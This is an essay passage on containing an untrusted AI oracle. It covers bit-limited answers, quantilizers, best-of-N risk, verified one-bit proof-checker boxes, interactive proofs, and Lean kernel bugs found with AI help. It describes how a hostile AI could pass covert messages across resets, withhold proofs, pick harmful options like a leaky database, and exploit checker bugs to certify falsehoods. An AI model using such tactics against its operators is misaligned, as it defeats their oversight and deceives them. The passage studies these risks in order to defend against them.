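The factor 2^k also appears in a proposal for making AI agents less extreme. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. The designers start with a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Each action in that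 fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible, so the expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which does at most 100 times as much. Setting q to 2^−k gives the factor 2^k.

Many developers of language models already use best-of-N sampling, to which the same arithmetic applies. A model writes N answers and a scoring program picks one, which is a k-bit choice if N = 2^k. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a case with only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe. The model writes the unsafe answer with probability ε, a faulty safety test passes it, and the scoring program ranks it above the safe one. The procedure then returns the unsafe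 answer if it appears at least once in N draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

If ε is one in a million, 1,024 draws have a 0.1% chance of including a bad answer, almost exactly the counting bound for 10 bits. With 2^20 draws, the chance is 65%, and the bound for 20 bits is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can only return answers that the base model could have written anyway. Its chance of finding a bad answer depends on how rare such answers are and how many draws it gets.

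### When a coin toss would already be dangerous

Each of these results multiplies a base rate, which somebody has to estimate. This is easy for some questions. If the operators asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable and a coin toss decided the answer, mathematicians might waste some years, but it is hard to see how a catastrophe would follow. Whoever makes the estimate should assume that people trust the random answer as much as they would trust the AI's, because they might ignore a coin toss but act immediately on an answer from an AI they consider brilliant.

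The bound gives no protection when Alice, in Yudkowsky's dialogue, asks which of two policies to adopt against the danger from AI. Suppose one policy would lead to disaster and the other would prevent it, and the operators can't tell which is which. A coin flip would choose the disastrous policy half the time, so p is 1/2 and the bound is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A hostile AI that knows the answer can make the disaster certain with one bit. Schroeder de Witt's objection to judging harm by the amount of information is based on cases like this.

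A question like this is both attractive and dangerous because so much depends on the answer. The operators can reduce the danger by first removing any option they would not accept from a coin toss. If both remaining policies are tolerable, the worst the AI can do is pick the less good one. But in an emergency, when people would most want advice, they may not have two policies they know to be tolerable.

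For many other questions, nobody knows p. A rate of one in a million is too low to measure by trying the procedure a few dozen times, and nobody would want to run such trials if the outcome could be a catastrophe. The operators have to estimate p by reasoning instead, and if the true rate is a thousand times their estimate, the true limit is also a thousand times the one they calculated. Quantilizers have the same weakness. MIRI notes that they depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

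### The choice between two databases

An exchange about Fischer's (2024) proposal in *How to safely use an optimizer* shows how easily people can misjudge the base rate. Fischer wanted to get useful designs from an untrusted oracle by adding a random constraint that rules out nearly all the acceptable answers. The proposal assumes that dangerous answers are a tiny share of the acceptable ones, because an answer must be highly optimised to serve a hidden purpose. If so, the constraint will probably rule out all the dangerous answers and still leave some safe ones.

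The writer Gwern objected in the comments that insecure plans are not rare, because security takes hard work and most plans leave something out. In Gwern's example, an oracle's plan for curing cancer uses rented computers, a database and more copies of the oracle to oversee parts of the work. The operators ask for the plan dozens of times, study every version and find nothing suspicious, but no version includes setting a password on the database. Within hours of the launch, outsiders find the database and copy its contents, and the oracle's model ends up on a public website.

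In Gwern's example, an oracle that has so far done nothing hostile gets one bit of influence, a choice between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. According to Gwern, MongoDB shipped with default login details, a mistake PostgreSQL's developers had corrected in the 1990s. The oracle picks MongoDB every time and gives truthful reasons. This raises the chance of a leak from zero to nearly certain.

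A reply in the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer* said that Gwern had picked an important bit, not a random one. Under Fischer's constraint, an oracle with two permitted answers can only choose between two complete plans that chance has left available, so it can't take a plan of its choosing and change the one detail that matters. Fischer agreed, and said that measuring optimisation in bits is a lot subtler than it first appears.

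Both sides are right about the arithmetic. If the operators let the oracle fill in the name of the database, a coin flip would pick the leaky one half the time, so p is close to 1/2 and the bound allows a leak to be nearly certain. If the oracle instead chooses between two random plans, its influence depends on how common leaky plans are. When one plan in a million leaks, the oracle can raise the chance of a leak to about two in a million. When half of them leak, there is a 3/4 probability that at least one of the two does, so a hostile oracle can raise the risk from 50% to 75%. The oracle would need far more than one bit to make dozens of separate plans all name the same database.

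Gwern's example therefore doesn't break the inequality, but it challenges the assumption that p is small. Fischer accepted that the method suits only goals that most acceptable answers would achieve without freeing the oracle. But Fischer argued that careful operators could prevent the leak by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan elsewhere, and that accidents and human hackers are far easier to guard against than a superintelligent opponent. Gwern answered that people had once expected to keep language models off the internet too, and then connected them. Another commenter compared the problem to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without mentioning radioactivity. An oracle can do that kind of harm without making a hostile choice, so all of it counts toward p.

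### Adding up the bits

Operators will want to ask an oracle more than one question. After T yes-or-no questions there are 2^T possible records of its answers, so the factor multiplying the base rate grows to 2^T. The base rate is now the chance of a catastrophe if coin flips decided all T answers. If that chance is one in a million, the limit rises to about 0.1% after ten questions and reaches 100% after twenty, at which point it guarantees nothing. Longer answers reach that point in fewer questions because the possible records multiply faster, as with the two oracles in the last section whose safe lists combined into L × L unvetted pairs.

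The factor grows this fast because the AI may coordinate its answers, using each one to set up the next. If each answer could do harm only by itself, the risks would add up instead of multiplying. Suppose answering any one question by coin flip carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm. The AI can at most double that, so twenty answers would carry a total risk of at most 40 in a million. Preventing coordination would therefore greatly lower the maximum risk.

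Toby Ord proposed an oracle that answers a single yes-or-no question and then returns to its original state. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks whether such an oracle could covertly send a dangerous message over many questions. Each reset erases the oracle's memory, so each fresh copy would have to work out which part of the message to send. Häggström concludes that this may be possible in principle, but that it is unclear whether an AI could do it in practice. Much depends on whether the AI can hide that some of its answers are dishonest, since a bit chosen to carry the message can't also be chosen to answer the question.

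The number of possible records can also be much smaller than 2^T. Smith compares two attacks on a password. In the first, the attacker asks whether the password equals a particular guess. Each "no" rules out only that guess, so k tests can separate only k + 1 cases. In the second, the attacker asks whether the password comes before or after a guess in some ordering. Each answer can halve the possibilities, so k tests can separate 2^k cases. A single test of either kind has two outcomes and so leaks one bit by Smith's measure; the difference in leakage appears only when the tests are repeated.

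Operators can limit how many bits an oracle reveals by shutting it down after a set number of "yes" answers. If they ask up to 100 yes-or-no questions and stop at the first "yes", there are only 101 possible records, which is less than 7 bits. If they stop at the second "yes", there are 5,051, or a little over 12 bits. Dwork and colleagues base one of their methods for reusing data on the same idea, that a short description can cover the whole exchange when nearly every answer is the expected one. The saving depends on the operators keeping to the stopping rule even when they want to ask another question.

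Even a correct total is only an upper limit, and the real leak may be far smaller. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example with ten parallel noisy channels. Adding up their capacities gives a limit of 4.1 bits, which would make a correct guess of the secret 17 times as likely. The true leakage was 0.13 bits, which makes a correct guess about 10% more likely. But the true leakage depends on which secrets are likely and how the channels behave. An operator facing a hostile AI can't assume that it will use its channels badly, so the upper limit is the safer number to plan with.

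The count of possible messages must also include every difference that the AI can produce and people outside can notice, even if the operators believe they are reading only one bit. An oracle that may answer "yes", "no" or nothing has three messages. With a base rate of one in a million, letting a yes-or-no answer arrive at any of 1,024 moments raises the limit from two in a million to 0.2%.

### Why a longer message can be safer

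The number of bits is a poor guide to danger when messages differ in the harm they can cause. The bound 2^k · p is the sum of h(m) over all the messages, so a long list of messages can have a smaller sum than a short one. For example, suppose the operators let an oracle name one of 1,024 chemical compounds for a laboratory to test, and each compound's test has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in catastrophe. The answer takes ten bits and the sum is about one in a million, whereas the choice between the two policies for handling AI takes one bit and has a sum of 1.

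Restricting the number of bits limits how much the AI's choice among the options can raise the risk above that of a random choice. It doesn't measure how dangerous the options are, so someone still has to examine them. It also doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, since an AI restricted to one bit can still send a false "yes".

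## A proof checker that lets out one bit

A verified bit, as in Alice's last design, rules out a false "yes". People choose a formal statement in advance, the prover submits a proof, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the operators destroy the proof unread. At a set time, the box releases a 1 if the checker accepted the proof and a 0 otherwise.

The other cases include a proof with a wrong step, a proof of some other statement, nonsense, and no submission. The operators also have to limit submission length, because a prover could otherwise keep the checker reading past the deadline.

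### What a 1 and a 0 mean

A formal proof is a list of lines. The checker tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few permitted rules, and whether the last line is the statement that people fixed in advance. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true ones, then every line of a valid proof is true, including the last. This holds no matter who wrote the proof. A hostile prover can choose which valid proof to submit, but it can't make a valid proof of a false statement. This property, called soundness, belongs to the rules, so a bug in the program that applies them could still make it accept an invalid proof.

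A 0 is much harder to interpret. The statement may be false, or true but impossible to prove from the axioms. A proof may exist but be too long for the limit or too hard for the prover to find. The prover may also have found a proof and withheld it.

Suppose the operators think a statement has a 50% chance of having a proof, and a cooperative prover would find nine out of ten of the proofs that exist. If the prover is cooperative, a 0 lowers the chance that a proof exists to about 9%. If it withholds every proof it finds, a 0 leaves the chance at 50%. Operators who don't know the prover's goals can't tell which figure applies.

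### Questions with short certificates

In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, Fischer extended this design beyond theorems to any question whose yes-answer has a certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding out whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a prover submits 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

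Computer scientists call the class of such questions NP. A type of yes-or-no question belongs to NP if there is a fast checking program V such that, for every input x,

the answer is yes exactly when some certificate w makes V(x, w) = 1.

"Fast" means that the running time is at most some polynomial in the length of x, such as its square or cube. The length of w must also be at most some polynomial in the length of x. Whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols is a question of this kind. It would not be if the proof could be any length, because a longer proof might always exist.

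Fischer calls a box that handles these questions an NP-Oracle. One checker could serve for all of them, because tens of thousands of problems in NP can be translated into one another, including finding groups of friends, colouring maps with three colours, and making a logical formula true (SAT).

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard to solve. Whether every problem in NP has a fast solution is the P versus NP question, which is still open. 3-SAT is a version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted a well-known conjecture, which many researchers had assumed to be true, that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. The new algorithm's time grows more slowly than any exponential but is still far from polynomial.

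Such results matter for the box's usefulness but not for its safety. If people had a fast method of their own, they would have no reason to consult an AI they don't trust, but a certificate's validity doesn't depend on how easy it was to find.

Fischer noted that a 0 is ambiguous and that people can't safely read the certificate behind a 1, because the prover may have chosen it from many possible ones. A commenter on the post added that a 1 would help little with a specification for, say, a nanotechnology system, because it would show that some design met the specification but people would still have to find one. Fischer replied that operators could recover the design through further yes-or-no questions. They would then need to trust some of the no-answers as well.

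### How a checker can verify a "no"

A solution to a logical formula is enough to prove that the formula has one. The obvious way to prove that a formula has no solution is to list every combination of values and mark each as a failure, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations. The question of whether a formula has no solution belongs to the class coNP, which contains the opposites of the questions in NP. Some formulas have a short proof that they have no solution, which a program can check, but nobody knows whether every formula without a solution has such a proof.

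An interactive proof replaces the written proof with a conversation. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The checker must be fast, but it can toss coins and use the results to decide what to ask. The exchange has to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, some prover can get the checker to accept with high probability.
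- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the checker to accept except with a small probability.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one network into the other. Nobody knows a short certificate for every such pair. The checker secretly picks one network by a coin toss, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either network, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

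The checker's coin flips are essential, because without them the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation. That transcript would be a certificate, so the conversation could handle only problems in NP.

With coins, the checker can handle far more. Interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long it takes. This theorem, from around 1990, is written IP = PSPACE, after the names of the two classes of questions. PSPACE includes both NP and coNP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. It also includes perfect play in many board games, extended to boards of any size. A fast checker can therefore confirm who wins from a given position without following every line of play.

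Fischer calls a box an IP-Oracle if the prover exchanges messages with such a checker inside it and only the verdict leaves. The exchange may take many rounds, but the operators still receive one bit.

### The sum-check protocol

Sum-check, a protocol by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, is the main technique in the proof of IP = PSPACE. It lets a prover convince a checker that a polynomial's values over all inputs of 0s and 1s add up to a certain total, without the checker doing the addition.

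At (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2xy has the values 0, 0, 1 and 3, which sum to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means dividing by 101 and keeping only the remainder.

The prover claims that the total is 4. It keeps x as a variable X and sums g over both values of y, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. It sends 4X to the checker, which evaluates it at X = 0 and X = 1 and adds the results to get 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.

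The prover could have sent a false polynomial that passes this test, so the checker picks a random number from 0 to 100. Suppose it picks X = 10. The polynomial 4X is then 40, so the prover has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 40. It sends g(10, Y) = 10 + 20Y. At Y = 0 and Y = 1 this equals 10 and 30, which add up to 40.

Suppose the coins now give Y = 7. The prover's polynomial then equals 10 + 140 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. Both variables now have values, so the checker can compute g(10, 7) itself. It also gets 49, so it accepts.

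A prover that falsely claimed a total of 5 could pass the early tests in the same way:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 4 | 5 |
| First polynomial | 4X | 5X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Its value at X = 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Second polynomial | 10 + 20Y | 10 + 30Y |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 30 = 40 | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Its value at Y = 7, modulo 101 | 49 | 18 |
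| The checker's own value of g(10, 7) | 49 | 49 |

The false claim passes every test except the last. It would pass that one too if either coin gave a value at which the prover's false polynomial agreed with the true one. For example, if the first coin had given X = 0, both 5X and 4X would have been 0, and the prover could have continued honestly from there. Two different polynomials of the form a + bX agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values, because 101 is prime. Each coin therefore gives the prover at most a 1/101 chance of getting away with the false claim, and the two together give at most 2/101, or about 2%.

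For n variables, a polynomial of degree at most d in each one, and a prime p, the chance of error is at most nd/p. The operators can lower this limit by running the protocol several times with new random choices and accepting only if every run succeeds, or by using a larger prime. Three runs reduce 2% to about 8 in a million. With the prime 2^61 − 1, one run of this example has a chance of error of less than one in 10^18.

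Allowing retries after a failure makes a false claim more likely to pass. A hostile prover loses nothing by being caught, and if the operators allowed it 100 attempts modulo 101 and accepted the first success, a false claim would get through about 86% of the time. The operators have to account for every attempt they might allow when they choose the prime.

#### Why the coins must be unpredictable

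The checker must pick its random number only after the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the first random number would be 10 could support the false total of 5 by sending 59 + 89X. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, and its value at 10 is 40, the same as the true polynomial's. The prover could then answer correctly in every later round, and the checker would accept the false claim with certainty.

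A written proof doesn't have this weakness, since nothing the prover knows about the checker can make an invalid line valid. An IP-Oracle therefore needs stronger isolation between prover and checker. If the prover can read the checker's memory or influence its random numbers, an output of 1 is no evidence that the claim is true.

#### The saving for large sums

With two variables, the checker could have added up the four values more easily. The protocol reduces its work when there are many variables. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proving how a developer trained a language model, describes how the work grows in general. The checker's work grows in proportion to the number of variables, plus one evaluation of g at the end, while the prover's work doubles with each added variable. If g has 40 variables, each of degree 1, the prover has to process about a trillion inputs, while the checker reads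 80 numbers.

### Certifying that a formula has no solution

To use sum-check on a logical formula, the operators turn the formula into a polynomial. They write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace the logical words with arithmetic:

- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a and b" becomes ab.
- "a or b" becomes a + b − ab.

The polynomial then equals 1 for every combination of values that makes the formula true and 0 for every other. Its total over all combinations is the number of solutions, so the claim "this formula has no solution" becomes "this polynomial adds up to 0". The prime has to be larger than the number of combinations, because if it were 101, for example, the polynomial for a formula with exactly 101 solutions would also add up to 0 modulo 101.

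No values of x and y satisfy the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y". Its polynomial is (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y). The prover's first message is X − X², which is 0 at both 0 and 1, as it should be. At X = 10 it is −90, or 11 modulo 101. A polynomial can be 0 at every combination of 0s and 1s without being 0 elsewhere, and the checker uses the random numbers to test it at these other points.

For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions, the polynomial has degree at most 400 in each variable. The checker accepts a false claim of "no solution" with probability at most 100 × 400/p. This is below one in 10^25 once p is larger than 2^100, so a hardware error is a more realistic worry. The checker reads at most 40,100 numbers instead of trying 10^30 combinations.

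Operators can now ask the prover for a certificate that the formula has a solution and, separately, for an interactive proof that it has none. If the prover gives neither, they know it couldn't or wouldn't answer, and they no longer mistake a missing answer for a "no".

To cover all of PSPACE, the protocol must also handle claims such as "I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have a move that wins". It turns each "there is" and "for all" into sums and products, and adds steps that keep the polynomials' degrees low.

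### The prover's extra work

Fischer worried that an interactive proof might require much more computation from the prover than solving the problem. If so, even a very capable AI might fail to answer, and a team that insisted on verified answers might fall behind one that didn't. The proof of IP = PSPACE shows only that the prover can compute its replies with a polynomial amount of memory, which Fischer called "not much of an upper limit".

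*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) puts the prover's time in the original protocols at 2^(c·S·log S) or more for a computation that uses S bits of memory, where c is a constant. A machine with S bits of memory has only 2^S possible states, so it must stop or repeat itself within 2^S steps. For large S, proving the result can therefore take longer than any computation that fits in that memory.

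Researchers have since looked for doubly efficient interactive proofs, in which the prover's time is at most polynomial in T, the number of steps in the computation, and the checker's time is much less than T. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built one for computations that split into many parallel parts. For example, adding up a million numbers takes about a million steps on one processor, but only 20 rounds if many processors add pairs at the same time. The checker's work in their protocol depends mainly on the number of rounds and the length of the input.

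Long computations that can't run in parallel are harder. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai, 2025) raised the limit on T to about n^√(log n/log log n) for computations that use polynomial memory, where n is the input length. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues raised it to about n^(log n) with a simpler method. If n is 1,024, the limit rises from about 2^17 steps to 2^100, ignoring the constants these formulas leave out.

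In the newer protocol, the prover sends checksums of snapshots of the machine taken at regular intervals. The snapshots divide the long computation into short ones, each running from one snapshot to the next. Checking a random sample of these would catch a prover that had falsified a large share of them, but would probably miss a single false one. The protocol therefore uses the checksums to commit the prover to one set of snapshots, and adds tests that make even a single false step cause conflicts in many places, so a random sample has a good chance of finding a conflict. It repeats this on shorter and shorter stretches of the computation until the checker can check what remains itself.

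These results reduce the overhead from an absurd amount to a polynomial one, but polynomial overhead can still be large. If T is a trillion steps, T² is 10^24. For some tasks the overhead is already much lower. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) develops protocols for a standard compact representation of logical formulas, and *iSMC* (2026) uses interactive certification in a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule.

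*Sable* (2026) applies sum-check to large language models. The prover shows that a model, run as specified, produced a particular output, down to the last bit. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process), the proof is 134.8 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A model can run as specified and still give a false answer, so this kind of proof cannot replace a proof of the answer itself.

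Many practical systems also don't rely on live coin tosses by the checker. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes the usual method, the Fiat-Shamir transform, which lets the prover write the whole proof at once. The prover computes the random numbers from its own messages with a hash function, a scrambling function whose output nobody should be able to steer. This is sound only if the prover lacks the computing power or mathematical insight to find messages that produce favourable numbers. Against an AI of unknown ability, a checker that tosses its own coins is safer, because the 2/101 in the example holds for any prover.

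Even the doubly efficient protocols don't fully resolve Fischer's worry. They bound the prover's work relative to T, the running time of a program that the operators can specify. An AI might quickly see that a formula has no solution when every known program would take years. An ordinary checker is enough if the AI can put its reasoning into a short formal proof, but otherwise the AI still has to carry out the slow computation to pass the protocol. A better algorithm, such as Anthropic's for 3-SAT, shortens that computation only if people trust the algorithm enough to specify it.

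### Models that prove their own answers

The theorems are simple if the prover has unlimited power, but a real prover would be a trained model. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes training Self-Proving models, which give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed checker. The proof applies to that particular answer, whereas the usual accuracy figure is an average and gives little information about any one answer.

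*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, an earlier version of the work, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. This problem has a short certificate. To show that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, a prover can point out that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

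*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the guarantee for these models is asymmetric. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including a malicious one, while the model's success at convincing the checker is only an average over some range of inputs. This suits a box well because poor training can produce more 0s but can't turn a false statement into a 1.

Shu and colleagues measured how often current AI agents can produce such proofs. Their test, Merlin-Bench, has 100 tasks, each of which limits the checker's error to at most 2^−23, about one in eight million. They built every task to have a workable solution but hid the method from the agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 tasks over three runs: 25 of the 36 that needed a single certificate, 21 of the 40 that needed several rounds of conversation, and 16 of the 24 that used existing proof tools,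 including Lean.

Many of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Among Sol's failed runs on the conversation tasks, 44% involved mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 9 of these tasks unaided, 14 with practical advice such as keeping a record of the checker's messages, and 22 when a prompt explained how the problem had been built and how to approach it. A 0 may therefore come from a prover that knew the right method but carried it out badly, and someone who sees only the output bit can't distinguish this from a prover withholding a proof.

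All these protocols require an exact definition of the question. Many tasks people want to give an AI depend on something no formula captures, such as a lawyer's opinion of each passage in a long contract. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat the lawyer as an oracle in the complexity-theory sense, which a program can consult but not inspect. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can handle every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the lawyer's opinions, a checker has to consult the lawyer about each one, so the prover saves it no work.

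Chen and colleagues found ways round this either when the source's answers follow a simple polynomial or when the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the opinions are wrong. In the second case, if the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the opinions, the checker has to ask for on the order of a hundred, multiplied by factors that depend on the protocol, even if the whole computation uses a million. Human judgements contain errors anyway, so a result that one mistaken opinion could overturn would not be worth much. But the checker needs access to the lawyer, so the box has to contain the lawyer or a record of the lawyer's judgements.

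## Whether the proof checker and the question can be trusted

A verified bit can be trusted only if the checker applies its rules correctly and the formal statement expresses the question the operators meant to ask. The prover's proof can't establish these conditions. A mistake in either can produce a misleading 1, and a hostile prover would look for such mistakes. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs far too long for anyone to read and became good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

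### The kernel and what surrounds it

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Its automated tools expand a short argument into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Riemann con leche* (2026), by Lean developer Joachim Breitner, explains that a proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it. The tools can therefore be large and full of mistakes without causing Lean to accept a false theorem.

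The kernel doesn't work alone. Its users also have to trust:

- **The axioms.** Lean has three standard ones, but a proof can add others. Anyone can "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom, so a checker has to list the axioms each proof uses.
- **The parser.** This translates the text people read into the form the kernel checks. If someone has changed the meaning of a symbol, people may read one statement while the kernel checks another.
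- **The compiler and the runtime.** The compiler turns the kernel's source code into machine instructions, and the runtime handles memory and arithmetic with large numbers.
- **The processor and memory.** A hardware fault can also change the verdict.

A Lean proof can also contain programs that run on the checking machine. The Lean manual's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead people or exploit bugs. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and a box's operators should too. They can give the kernel only the finished proof and never run the prover's code alongside it.

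Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that some kernels do too much. Set theory needs only a few axioms, and people can derive recursive functions and data structures from them with a lot of tedious work. Lean's designers built support for such things into the kernel, where a mistake can make the whole system unsound. Paulson prefers proof assistants with smaller kernels, such as HOL Light. The argument is even stronger for a box, because the prover does the tedious work. Some questions in the last section need an even smaller checker, such as a sum-check verifier, which does little more than arithmetic modulo a prime.

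#### Computer algebra as a restricted oracle

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes mathematical software as a "domain-specific oracle", a component that a larger system consults on one subject. Its main example is the computer algebra system, a program such as Maple that manipulates formulas.

Computer algebra systems are large collections of algorithms with no kernel to check their answers, and they give wrong answers in special cases. For example, the usual formula for the integral of x^n is x^(n+1)/(n+1). If a user substitutes n = −1, the formula divides by zero, although the correct answer is ln x. Sarma and Hay worried that a more general AI could exploit such errors to mislead people.

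Theorem provers are more reliable than computer algebra systems but often worse at algebra, so researchers have combined the two. In one experiment, the proof assistant Isabelle set up a proof by induction that n^5 ≤ 5^n for every whole number n from 5 upwards, and the algebra system Maple expanded (x + 1)^5. Neither system could have proved the result alone. But if Isabelle accepts Maple's output without checking it, the proof is no more reliable than Maple. A system called HOLCAS avoids this problem by building the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which proves each simplification correct.

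Sarma and Hay also proposed proof checkers for such combined systems and, as an easier measure, a rough confidence rating for each step that relies on computer algebra. A rating might help a mathematician decide what to recheck, but it wouldn't protect a box, because a hostile prover could put its error in a highly rated step. The prover can use any algebra system while searching, as long as the checker verifies the results.

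### Checker bugs and the AI systems that found them

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker.

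The disproof was invalid. Lean's chief architect, De Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition, and that an unrelated bug in the old nanoda let the same proof through. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura describes the kernel bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

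AI also helped people find other bugs that summer. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with finding a kernel bug that the developers fixed on 22 July. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which Nanoda caught.

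Some of the bugs lay outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem. The security company found the bug, in a function for handling text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. In *log who watches the watchers*, Kirancodes describes testing lean-zip, a file-compression program with formal proofs of correctness. The tests found a memory error in Lean's runtime and a bug in a part of lean-zip that the proofs didn't cover.

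In these cases, people were looking for bugs or had asked an AI to look. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions, apart from publicity stunts made to look that way. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such bugs to prove a false statement, but sees no sign that this is happening. Aaronson noted that as of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong.

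That record is good evidence about current AI systems and published proofs, but weaker evidence about a box, which people build because they suspect the prover is hostile. People also found the Collatz error quickly because anyone could examine the file. Alice's box destroys the proof, so if someone found a bug in the checker a year later, the operators couldn't tell whether an earlier output of 1 had depended on that bug.

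Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being provable, and the prover can find a proof if there is one. Suppose also that the checker has a 10% chance of containing a bug the prover can exploit, and that the prover will exploit it when no proof exists. If the output is 1, there is still about a 9% chance that the statement has no proof. Reducing a protocol's error to one in 10^18 gains the operators almost nothing if the program that runs it is this unreliable.

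### Second kernels and verified kernels

The operators can put several checkers in the box and release a 1 only if they all accept. The output is still one bit. Each extra checker can only make a false 1 harder to get, but it can also cause more 0s, because any checker may run out of time or memory.

On 30 July, Paulson doubted that second checkers help much, knowing of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. In the Collatz case, both the kernel and the second checker had failed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake from OpenAI's search. Those results show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses, although they came from a deliberate search and not from a false proof that someone had believed.

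The checkers have to be independent. Lean4lean, another Lean checker, had the same bug as the main kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design. Even when their bugs are unrelated, two checkers protect better against accidents than against an opponent. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a bug in both, but the Collatz file used a bug in each, and a hostile prover could do the same on purpose.

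A stronger remedy is a checker with a proof of its own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that sets can stand in for all the objects in the proof and make its statements true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "false". This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, provided the set theory is consistent.

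The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is partly circular. If the kernel has a bug that the proof depends on, the guarantee fails. Because an AI, Claude, wrote the proof, people who distrust AI provers have a particular reason to recheck it with other kernels.

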